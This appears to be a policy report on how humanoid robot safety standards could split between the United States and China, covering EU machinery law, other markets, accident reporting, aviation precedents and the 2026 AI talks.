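Component suppliers have one of the clearest interests in a shared standard. A company that sells motors or sensors to robot makers in both countries would rather certify one version, and the FCC's robot listing does not cover parts sold separately. Suppliers such as Novanta and Daimon Robotics also help draft standards. However, a supplier whose product already matches a national standard may be less keen to replace that standard.

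Patents probably matter less for robot safety standards than they did for phone standards. Farrell and Simcoe list patents among the main causes of conflict over standards, and many standards bodies require members to disclose essential patents and license them on reasonable terms. But few patents become essential when a safety standard only sets a limit, such as a maximum force. Patents would matter more if the standard required a particular kneeling motion or type of sensor. With few essential patents, robot makers have less reason to fight over them, but they also can't expect the kind of royalties that gave Huawei a reason to support a worldwide 5G standard.

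Insurers need to predict how often a robot will injure someone and how much the injury will cost. They can do this sooner if robots in many places follow one standard and companies report accidents in the same way. Insurers have helped create safety standards before. In the 1890s, American fire insurers paid for the electrical testing laboratory that became UL. But an insurer that covers only American warehouses could manage with an American standard, so insurance is a stronger reason for agreement within a country than between countries.

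Product liability law makes standards matter even when they are voluntary. The guide to robot standards from OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, lists ISO's robotics committee and ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, so lawyers have an obvious place to look after an accident. Following a standard helps an American maker in court but does not fully protect it. In 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, even though most tugs did not have them. China's product quality law has long given standards a more direct role by treating a product as defective if it fails an applicable national safety standard.

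American courts could also push makers toward the stricter of two national standards. Someone injured by a robot in the United States can often win by showing that a reasonable, safer design was available. If the Ohio company sold a version in China that knelt before cutting power and one at home that collapsed, an injured worker's lawyer could use the Chinese version as evidence. The company might decide to sell the safer version in both countries, even if their governments never agreed on a standard.

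## Whose standards other markets will adopt

Chinese makers can no longer ship new humanoid models to the United States without the Pentagon's approval, so the rules in Europe, the rest of Asia and the Gulf now have more influence over what they build. American makers also want to sell there. If those countries adopt the same safety standard, exporters on both sides have a reason to design for it, even if Washington and Beijing never agree.

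Small markets matter more when they accept the same safety system. Suppose again that a separate safety system costs $5 million and that a maker earns $4,000 on each exported robot. A Chinese company that sells 500 humanoids each in Europe, South Korea and the Gulf would lose $3 million in each market if each required its own system. If all three accepted the same one, the company would make $1 million overall.

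China may limit the supply of its robots to other markets. From 29 December 2026, Chinese companies will need a license to export legged and wheeled robots above weight limits of 65 to 80 kilograms, along with some robot joints and software, according to Modern Robotics' *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026). Small humanoids fall below the limits, but foreign buyers of full-size ones may have to wait for Beijing to decide on a license.

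### What European law requires

The European Union has the most developed law on robots outside China and the United States. Its Machinery Regulation will replace a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, and the EU's recent delays to its AI rules do not change that date, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026).

The regulation lists essential health and safety requirements, which are compulsory goals rather than detailed designs. The manufacturer assesses the risks, reduces them, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the robot. No member state may then block the robot for reasons the regulation covers, so the manufacturer can sell it in all 27 EU countries with one declaration.

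Some requirements in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) apply to machines with "self-evolving behaviour", a term aimed at machine learning:

- The control system must not let the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space.
- The machine must record data on the safety decisions its software makes, and the maker must keep the data for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
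- Where relevant, the machine must tell its operators what it is about to do and why.

The limit on tasks is hard to apply to humanoids. A welding robot has an obvious task and workspace, but a humanoid that takes spoken instructions has neither until its maker writes them down. If the maker defines the task as broadly as "helping around the warehouse", the limit restricts very little.

European law is clearer about emergency stops. As under the old directive, a stop must end the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks, and it may trigger protective movements. This would allow a humanoid to kneel under power and make cutting its power in mid-stride hard to defend.

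The regulation excludes machines specially designed for temporary use in research laboratories and those designed for the military or police. It also excludes household appliances that fall under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is plainly a household appliance, but a humanoid that folds laundry and carries an elderly person's shopping is harder to classify.

### How an ISO text gains legal force in Europe

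A maker can meet the regulation without following any standard, but a harmonised standard makes the job much easier. This is a European standard written at the request of the European Commission, the EU's executive. An ISO text usually becomes one in four steps:

1. CEN, the European standards body for most machinery, votes on the draft in parallel with ISO, under an agreement from 1991.
2. CEN's national members publish the finished text as their own standard and withdraw any that conflict with it.
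3. The Commission checks whether the text meets the law's requirements.
4. The Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From that day, authorities must presume that a machine built to the standard meets the requirements it covers.

About 800 harmonised standards supported the old directive, and 49% of them came from ISO or its electrical counterpart, according to the minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). European countries probably also hold enough seats on ISO's robotics committee to defeat a draft if they vote together. Chinese and American companies that want to sell in Europe therefore have good reason to care what ISO decides.

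EU recognition of a published standard can be slow. ISO published the new edition of its industrial robot standard in early 2025, but *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) did not list it until 7 September 2026. The listing ends with the old directive in January 2027, so makers who follow the standard will be legally presumed to comply for only about four and a half months, unless the Commission lists it again under the new regulation. The Commission is reviewing some 670 older standards for relisting and will attach restrictions to those that don't cover new requirements, such as those on AI.

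If ISO finishes 25785-1, its standard for balancing robots, in mid-2028 and the Commission takes as long to list it as before, the listing would come around the start of 2030. Humanoid makers will have to work without that listing until then. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers that have no harmonised standard to follow to base their risk assessments on current technical standards, and to also consider the latest science and technology if they want to limit their liability.

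Europe does not always accept what ISO writes. In April 2026 France told the Commission's expert group that a draft revision of ISO 12100, the basic standard on machine risk assessment, clashed with the new regulation. The regulation calls for physical guards around dangerous moving parts, while the draft would allow other protection where guards are impractical. The group broadly agreed that the draft needed to change. This could matter a great deal for humanoids, because a robot that walks among workers cannot be fenced off.

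France has challenged a standard for ride-on lawnmowers that Europe had adopted from ISO, because accident data showed that the mowers could roll over. A member state could do the same to a humanoid standard if robots that met it repeatedly fell on people.

If the standards bodies refuse the Commission's request for a standard or miss the deadline, the Commission can write common specifications, which give the same legal presumption as a standard would. A long deadlock at ISO between the United States and China could therefore leave Europe with its own specifications.

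### When a maker needs an outside examiner

The makers of most machines can sign the declaration without an outside check. That includes makers of humanoids that do not use machine learning for safety, even though no harmonised standard covers these robots. But if a machine uses self-evolving behavior to perform a safety function, a notified body must examine it. Notified bodies are testing organizations that EU governments have approved for this work.

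The Ohio company's humanoid might use three neural networks. The first controls how the robot grips a box and needs no outside examiner, because it has no safety function. The second detects people in the camera image and slows the robot, which is clearly a safety function. The third keeps the robot upright. Balancing is part of ordinary walking, but if the company also relies on that network to bring the robot safely to its knees in an emergency, the network is probably performing a safety function too.

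The EU has not defined "self-evolving". On a narrow reading, the term covers only software that keeps learning after sale, so a network that the company trains in Ohio and then freezes would not need examination. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* also includes networks trained before use. *Self-Evolving Behaviour in Machinery*, from the testing company Intertek, says that pre-trained models may count too. Both organizations sell this kind of testing, so they gain from a broad reading. The broad reading still fits the purpose of the rule better, because freezing a network does not make its decisions easier to check.

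If the broad reading prevails, most walking humanoids will need approval from a notified body. The Danish institute describes itself as one of the few in Europe approved for the work, so makers may have to wait. They would also need further approval after retraining a safety network if the change could affect the robot's compliance.

### The AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act

Until 27 July 2026, a humanoid with AI in its safety system faced two overlapping sets of European requirements, one for machinery and one under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect that day and made the Machinery Regulation the main framework, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). KAN, a German commission on workplace safety standards, notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that the change came at short notice and was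 long contentious.

The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that protect people as well as the AI Act would have, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own harmonised standards on AI, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The Commission has not yet written the new requirements, so nobody knows how strict they will be.

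The AI Act will probably still apply to robot functions unrelated to physical safety. For example, a warehouse humanoid that scored workers' performance could count as a high-risk system. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned AI that infers workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. China's planned ethics standard would instead require a switch to turn off a robot's emotional mode.

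The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a network. It requires makers to design for security, fix vulnerabilities and provide updates. The first European standard to support it came out on 18 November, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The Machinery Regulation's own rules on protecting safety software from tampering start in January. Industry groups asked for a delay to align the two laws, but the Commission said in April that it did not foresee one.

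| Date | What starts to apply to humanoids in the EU |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Duty to report exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 9 December 2026 | New product liability rules, which treat software as a product |
| 20 January 2027 | Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for the high-risk uses it lists, such as evaluating workers |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
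| 2 August 2028 | Latest date for the new AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

The European Union had planned to apply the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 but delayed them, and said one reason was that standards were late.

These cybersecurity rules apply equally to robots from Shenzhen, Ohio and Munich, and they come much closer than the American rule to a test of actual security.

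### CE marks on Chinese humanoids

Some Chinese humanoids already carry the CE mark. AgiBot announced in 2025 that its A2 humanoid had European certificates under the machinery and radio directives.

By putting a CE mark on a humanoid, the maker declares that the robot complies with EU law. The old machinery directive requires an outside examination only for certain listed types of dangerous machine, and humanoids are not among them, so any certificate from a testing company is voluntary. Since no harmonised standard covers a walking humanoid in a warehouse, the declaration rests mainly on the maker's risk assessment. The mark may also refer only to the rules on radio equipment, so a buyer should check whether the declaration names the machinery law.

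Every robot that a company first places on the EU market from 20 January must meet the new regulation, even if the company already sold the same model with a mark under the old directive.

Chinese makers can get help with this locally. The German testing company TÜV NORD promoted its robot services at a humanoid conference in Hangzhou in June (*TUV北德受邀亮相中国具身智能与人形机器人创新峰会*, 2026). This shows a European certifier seeking Chinese customers while the FCC is cutting off laboratories in China, though it doesn't show that TÜV NORD has certified any humanoid.

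### Japan and South Korea

Japan has long worked through ISO. A Japanese government project on robots for daily life supplied much of the research behind ISO 13482, the standard for personal care robots, and in 2014 a Panasonic bed that turns into a wheelchair became one of the first products certified to it. Since 2013 the labor ministry has let companies run industrial robots beside people without a fence if they assess the risks or follow the ISO standards. Japanese robot makers export much of what they build, so separate national standards would hurt them badly.

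South Korea also adopts ISO's robot standards, and Korean experts have led ISO work on how to measure the performance of service robots. But the country has sometimes written its own rules rather than wait. Since November 2023, it has allowed delivery robots on sidewalks if they pass a Korean safety certification. Korea also has a stake in the American side of the humanoid debate, because Hyundai controls Boston Dynamics.

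Neither country appears to have adopted a Chinese humanoid standard. Both have robot makers that compete with China's, and their robots also count as foreign under the American ban. Both countries therefore have reason to support an ISO standard that neither Washington nor Beijing controls.

### The Gulf and Southeast Asia

No country in the Gulf or Southeast Asia appears to require robots to meet a Chinese humanoid standard or carry a Chinese certificate. These countries have little to adopt so far, because China's first six national standards for humanoids don't take effect until April 2027.

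Saudi Arabia's machinery rules largely follow the European model. Importers register regulated products on a government platform and obtain a certificate from an approved body. A Chinese maker with a good technical file for the European market would have done much of the work the Saudi rules require.

Singapore generally relies on international standards and adds its own where local buildings need them. In 2021 it published a specification for how robots exchange data with elevators and automatic doors. A country can write a compatibility standard like this without changing the rules on falls or stopping.

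Indonesia's high-speed railway between Jakarta and Bandung, which opened in 2023, shows how Chinese standards spread. Chinese companies helped build it, largely to Chinese technical standards, under a deal that also included a loan and the trains. Something similar could happen with robots if a port or an airport bought a whole fleet from one Chinese supplier, along with control software and maintenance. The contract might then name Chinese standards even if national law did not.

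China's cooperation agreements have had much less visible effect. By 2023 it had signed more than 100 documents on standards with organizations in about 65 countries. The signatories typically agree to exchange information, translate texts or explore mutual recognition. These agreements may make later adoption easier, but they do not require a Saudi importer, for example, to test a robot's balance by the Chinese method.

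Many countries accept test results from Chinese laboratories. Under an international scheme for electrical equipment, certifiers in more than 50 countries, including China, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and Indonesia, use each other's reports to avoid repeating tests. But the laboratories test against international standards, so the scheme builds trust in Chinese testing without leading other countries to adopt Chinese requirements. The scheme also doesn't cover the risk of robots falling over.

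### Could Europe set the common rule?

Companies often apply European rules worldwide because making one product is cheaper than making two. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect". It is strongest when a company cannot easily vary the product between markets. A humanoid's legs, brakes and padding are expensive to vary, so a European requirement on falling or stopping could shape robots sold in Riyadh and Seoul. Data storage and emotional features are mostly software, which a maker can change for each country, so European rules on them are less likely to spread this way.

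The size of Europe's market is a weaker reason than it used to be to expect other markets to adopt its standards. China installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, while EU installations fell by 11% (Popa 2026, *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'*). Chinese humanoid makers will probably design for their home market first and then adapt their robots for Europe.

The complaint that Europe is slow is largely justified. It took about a year and a half to list its industrial robot standard, and it postponed its AI rules partly because the related standards were late. The Commission proposed in October to speed up standard-setting and give small companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). The EU's ombudswoman has also asked the Commission for more openness in how standards bodies write AI standards,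 according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Both are reasonable, though more consultation could use up some of the time that the reforms save.

Europe may also add restrictions that other countries do not want. The dispute over guards could produce a European version of ISO 12100, and the limit on a robot's "defined task" has no clear match in ISO's humanoid work. In January 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would let the EU restrict high-risk technology suppliers in critical sectors. If the EU used these powers against Chinese robots, its safety rules would matter much less to the companies that make most of them.

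Europe seems more likely to spread ISO's rules on physical safety than to write the world's rules for robot AI. Its influence is weakest until it lists a standard for balancing robots, perhaps in 2030. Before then, a Chinese company could cite China's 2027 standards in its European technical file as evidence of current good practice. The standards would not give the company a legal presumption that its robot complies, but European inspectors would have few other finished documents on humanoids to compare them with.

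## What a split would do to international work on robot safety

No known agreement requires the United States or China to tell the other when a humanoid injures someone. A split in standards would mostly prevent future cooperation rather than end what exists now. But the two countries do share a drafting committee at ISO, a good deal of academic research, and some suppliers to their robot makers. The damage would depend on which of these links a split cut.

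### Who has to report a robot accident today

An American employer must tell OSHA, the workplace safety agency, within 8 hours of learning that a worker has died on the job. It has 24 hours to report an amputation, the loss of an eye or a worker's admission to hospital. If a robot was involved, the report need not give its model or software version, and nobody has to report a robot that falls over in an empty aisle. To count American deaths involving robots, Larry Layne of NIOSH, the federal research institute for workplace safety, had to search accident records by keyword. He found 41 between 1992 and 2017.

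In November 2026, NIOSH asked the public eight questions about humanoid robots, including which hazards to workers matter most, but it proposed no new rules, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *NIOSH Asks for Input on Keeping Workers Safe Around Humanoid Robots* (2026).

The rules for household products are stricter. Makers, importers and sellers must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a dangerous defect. In 2026 the CPSC announced a civil penalty against a treadmill company that had failed to report a fall hazard immediately. The same duty would apply to companies that make or sell a household humanoid that tends to fall on people. But by law these reports generally stay confidential until the company agrees to a recall or another remedy.

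In China, a 2007 regulation gives an employer one hour to report a workplace accident to the local safety authority. Officials need not pass the report higher than the city government if fewer than three people died and the accident was not otherwise large. If a robot fell and killed one worker in Suzhou, a national robot specialist might never hear of it. Since 2020, companies have had two working days to report consumer products that have caused or could cause death or serious injury. They must also report any recall of their products abroad.

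Companies in the United States have had to report certain self-driving car crashes since 2021, but neither country has a similar system dedicated to humanoids. Shaoshan Liu points out in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026) that China's 2026 plan for humanoid standards does not set up regular reports on where robots work or what happens to them. China may still create a reporting system for humanoids first. If officials added accident reports to its robot-tracking platform and its planned standard on data recording, China would have a far better record of robot failures than the United States does.

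### Incidents and tests that don't match

Split requirements could make the two countries' accident figures impossible to compare, because a standard usually defines the terms that engineers use in their reports. For example, a fleet's robots might fall 100 times in a year, hitting a person in four of those falls and causing a serious injury in one. A country that counts falls would record 100 incidents, a country that counts contact with people would record four, and a country that counts serious injuries would record one. A reader comparing the totals might think that one country's robots were a hundred times as dangerous as another's.

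A difference in how the two countries define a fall would be easy to fix, because they could agree on a definition without agreeing on how a robot must avoid falling. The Chinese-led dataset project at ISO already has a planned part on locomotion that would cover falls and recovery.

A split would make test results harder to compare. An American laboratory might test balance by pushing a robot at chest height, 1.3 meters above the floor, while a Chinese laboratory might push at the hip, at 0.9 meters. The same push has over 40% more turning effect about the feet when applied at the chest. An American buyer could learn little from a pass in the Chinese test about how the robot would do in the American one, even if both certificates were labeled "push test".

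Split testing can cause this loss even when both countries use the same standard, if the standard lets each laboratory choose the height of the push. Laboratories in other fields deal with such differences by testing the same object and comparing results. The FCC's laboratory rules cover only radio tests, so they would not prevent laboratories from doing the same for fall tests.

### The same fault in two fleets

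Warnings about defects depend more on markets than on standards. Suppose the Ohio company's humanoid and a Chinese humanoid use the same joint sensor from a German supplier. They could share this part even with the American market closed to Chinese humanoids, since the FCC's ban exempts separate parts. When the sensor overheats, it sometimes repeats its last reading for a fraction of a second. The balance controller then corrects for a posture the robot no longer has, and the robot falls.

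In this example, which uses invented numbers, the fault causes one fall in every 200,000 hours of operation, each robot works 4,000 hours a year, and engineers need to see five similar falls before they recognize a pattern.

| | American fleet alone | Chinese fleet alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots | 500 | 5,000 | 5,500 |
| Hours of operation per year | 2 million | 20 million | 22 million |
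| Falls per year from this fault | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Average time until the fifth fall | 6 months | 18 days | 17 days |

Under separate systems, the Chinese maker would recognize the pattern after about 18 days and complain to the supplier. If nobody had been badly hurt, the maker would probably not have to tell any government. The supplier is the only company with customers in both countries. It might warn the Ohio company, but it might instead fix the next batch quietly, or a contract might forbid it from discussing one customer's problems with another. Without a warning, the Ohio company would need about six months to recognize the pattern. OSHA would learn of the falls only if one killed or seriously injured a worker, and the report would probably not mention the sensor.

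Under a shared system, the Chinese maker would file a report with the sensor's part number and the robot's software version. If the Ohio company received an alert three days later, it would have a better than even chance of learning about the fault before any of its own robots fell. It could then send an update that stops the robot when the joint gets too hot.

In this example, sharing saves the American side more than five months and the Chinese side about a day, so China would have little reason to join for this fault alone. It might gain more if American robots do different work and reveal faults that Chinese robots haven't encountered, or if joining helped Chinese makers win the trust of European buyers.

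Delays in sharing safety information between the two countries come mainly from split markets. When one company sells the same household robot in both countries, existing law partly substitutes for a shared reporting system. Under American rules, the company should consider accidents abroad when it decides whether to report a defect, and under Chinese rules, it must report foreign recalls. The ban on new foreign-made robots will leave fewer companies with reporting duties in both countries.

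Governments restricted the exchange of information about security flaws before anyone drafted a humanoid standard. Since 2021, China has required makers of networked products to report software vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. The same rules forbid sharing details of unpublished vulnerabilities with foreign organizations other than the product's maker. A shared safety standard would not lift that restriction.

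Some warnings would still get through. Under Europe's Cyber Resilience Act, a Chinese company that sells robots in Europe must give European authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Independent researchers also publish what they find, as they did with the attack on Unitree robots in 2025.

### Fewer meetings and looser rules

At standards meetings, engineers learn things that never appear in the final text. For example, a Chinese expert who argues that a proposed fall test is too gentle may explain which robots passed it and then fell in a factory. If the two countries wrote separate requirements, their experts would have less reason to attend the same meetings. But distrust can keep engineers silent even when the standard is shared, as it did with American companies in 5G committees after the 2019 Huawei restrictions.

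Academic work seems less vulnerable to a split. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 500 papers about attacks on AI systems and defenses against them. The team found, for instance, that the way robots combine several senses is fragile. It included researchers from Fudan University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the University of California, Berkeley, and Johns Hopkins University. This kind of cooperation can continue while markets are closed, though academics rarely have access to companies' accident records.

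Separate standards could also pressure governments to relax their own. A port in the Gulf might accept robots certified to either an American or a Chinese standard. If one standard let a humanoid walk faster near people than the other did, makers bound by the lower limit would probably ask their government to raise it.

Such pressure arises only if the two countries' requirements split and a third market accepts either standard. The American ban could add to it by making Chinese companies more dependent on sales elsewhere. There is no public evidence yet that either government has weakened a humanoid rule to win exports. European law works against the pressure by setting its own minimum, and a port operator that has seen a robot fall on a dockworker may be willing to pay for the stricter certificate.

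### What rival standards could teach

Nobody yet knows the best way for a humanoid to stop, which is a good reason not to settle on one method too early. If China required robots to kneel and the United States let them sink to the floor with their joints damped, each country would learn something it could not learn under a single standard.

Learning which method is safer would take a lot of operating experience. If kneeling caused 10 injuries and sinking caused 20, each over ten million hours of operation, kneeling would look twice as safe. But a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the two methods were equally safe. Engineers would also need to know that both countries had counted injuries the same way and used their robots for similar work. Rival requirements are much more useful when countries share a system for reporting incidents.

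A common standard can also spread a mistake. Boeing gave its 737 MAX airliner software that could push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the plane in 2017, and regulators elsewhere largely relied on its work. Crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia then killed 346 people. China's regulator made its own judgment and grounded the plane on 11 March 2019, the day after the second crash and two days before the FAA did.

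The same could happen with a robot standard if a committee chose a fall test that left out a common type of fall. With two tests, one might catch what the other missed. But the MAX case is a poor argument for cutting ties, since China could act so quickly only because it had heard about accidents in other countries.

### How aviation regulators rely on each other

The United States and China signed an aviation safety agreement in 2005 and added detailed procedures for approving aircraft and parts in 2017. The exporting country's regulator checks and certifies a design. The importing country's regulator then concentrates on unusual features and points where its own rules differ, so it doesn't have to repeat every test, but it can still refuse the aircraft. China modeled its airliner rules closely on American ones, which makes this easier, though the two sets of rules don't have to match.

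Both countries also follow the safety rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency. The country responsible for an aircraft's design sends mandatory safety information to the countries where it flies, and those countries report faults back. After a crash, the investigating country must notify the country of design and let it take part.

When a Boeing 737 operated by China Eastern crashed in March 2022, American investigators joined the investigation and helped recover data from the flight recorders. But three years later China still had not published a final report, although international rules call for one within 12 months if possible. Rules that require countries to notify others of an accident are evidently easier to enforce than rules that require them to explain what caused it.

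Recognition has also been lopsided. China has accepted many Boeing airliners after its own review, while the FAA has certified little from China beyond a small propeller plane, the Y-12. The FAA spent years following China's certification of a regional jet, the ARJ21, to judge whether it could rely on the Chinese regulator's methods, but it never certified the jet. China's larger C919 entered service in 2023 on Chinese approval alone. China's acceptance of American planes has limits too, and it did not clear the 737 MAX to fly again until December 2021, more than a year after the FAA did.

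Aviation shows that two rival countries can use each other's test results without identical rules or much trust. Robots lack several of the conditions that made this possible. Airliners come in a few models, which regulators follow for decades, and they fly between countries, so each government has an obvious interest in the safety of the other's planes. A warehouse humanoid doesn't cross borders as it works, and its maker may change the software every month.

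The two countries would also have to decide who signs any agreement. In China, the certification administration or the industry ministry could sign. The United States has no official certificate for a robot's balance or stopping that China could accept. An agreement to exchange accident notices would be more realistic, since OSHA and the CPSC already receive some. The CPSC signed a memorandum on product safety with its Chinese counterpart in 2004, which is a precedent for household robots.

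### What the 2026 talks cover

American and Chinese leaders discussed AI safety several times in 2026, but no published account of their agreements mentions civilian robots or product standards.

Earlier official talks, held in Geneva in May 2024, had gone badly. The United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. China's industry ministry, which runs the humanoid committee, was one of the supporting agencies, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. No official dialogue followed for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argued that practical cooperation should continue alongside competition.

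Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart the talks when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Analysts at Fudan University expected the new round to focus more on trade, because the two countries' trade negotiators were coordinating it. That could one day make the talks a good place to discuss robots, since trade officials also deal with certification and market access.

In September the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Their statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American fact sheet does not define an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for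 incidents that threaten national security. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state actors using AI for cyber or biological threats, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026).

Hackers taking control of thousands of humanoids at once might fit one of those descriptions, though a humanoid falling on a warehouse worker would not. The channel could therefore matter for the most extreme robot accidents, but it probably won't grow into a joint safety regime soon. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, welcomed the dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance".

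Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump opposed global AI regulation, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) reported an agreement on guardrails but no details that would apply to robots.

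Bessent said afterwards that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The agreement might affect armed robots, though Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how it would work. The leaders are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

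Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants members to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
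- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards before the Miami meeting. This is the only one of the three initiatives that refers to standards, but the announcement is about the most advanced AI models and does not mention robots. The compact is still a British proposal, but the United States and China are both G20 members, and if they accepted a duty to report incidents, that duty might eventually apply to companies whose models control humanoids.

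### Databases, test suites and certificates

Shaoshan Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, has proposed one of the more practical starting points. Large users of robots, companies that install them and operators of robot platforms would file regular reports. Each report would list the robot system and its model version, the companies responsible, the site, the tasks and the hours of operation. Liu's warehouse example also includes safety incidents.

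Liu's proposed reporting form is mainly meant to show how robots change people's jobs, but it would also serve safety well. Dividing the number of falls by the hours of operation gives a fall rate, and the model version can be used to identify other robots that might have the same fault. Liu would make reporting a condition of access to the market where the robot works, so the United States and China could adopt the same form separately, without a treaty.

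Liu acknowledges that companies might manipulate their figures and proposes automatic records that outsiders can audit. The reports would also need to cover near misses, which are far more common than injuries. A good model is the aviation program NASA has run for the FAA since 1976, which collects confidential reports from pilots and others, removes the names and publishes the lessons. People are more willing to admit mistakes to an organization that can't punish them. A university or a group of insurers could do the same for robots. Both countries restrict the export of some personal data, so they would do better to exchange written summaries than video from a robot's cameras.

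A shared suite of tests would also be useful, though it would be easier to build for falls than for security. The survey by Li and colleagues sorts attacks by the part of the system they target, from a robot's senses to its planning and memory, and laboratories could use these categories as a common checklist. But a test that finds a new way to take over a robot also gives attackers a method to copy. American and Chinese laboratories might share tests based on published attacks and keep the others private.

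*Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) calls for mandatory testing and certification, and for industry-led standards to provide clarity until slower laws and international agreements arrive. It covers the United States, the European Union and Britain, and acknowledges that China deserves more attention. The limited attention to China is a serious gap in a plan for international safety because Chinese companies make so many humanoids.

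Mandatory certification in the United States would create an American agency that examines how robots fall and stop. This would give Chinese regulators a counterpart they now lack, whose findings they could accept. The requirement might at first look like another barrier to Chinese robots, especially if American regulators accepted only American laboratories.
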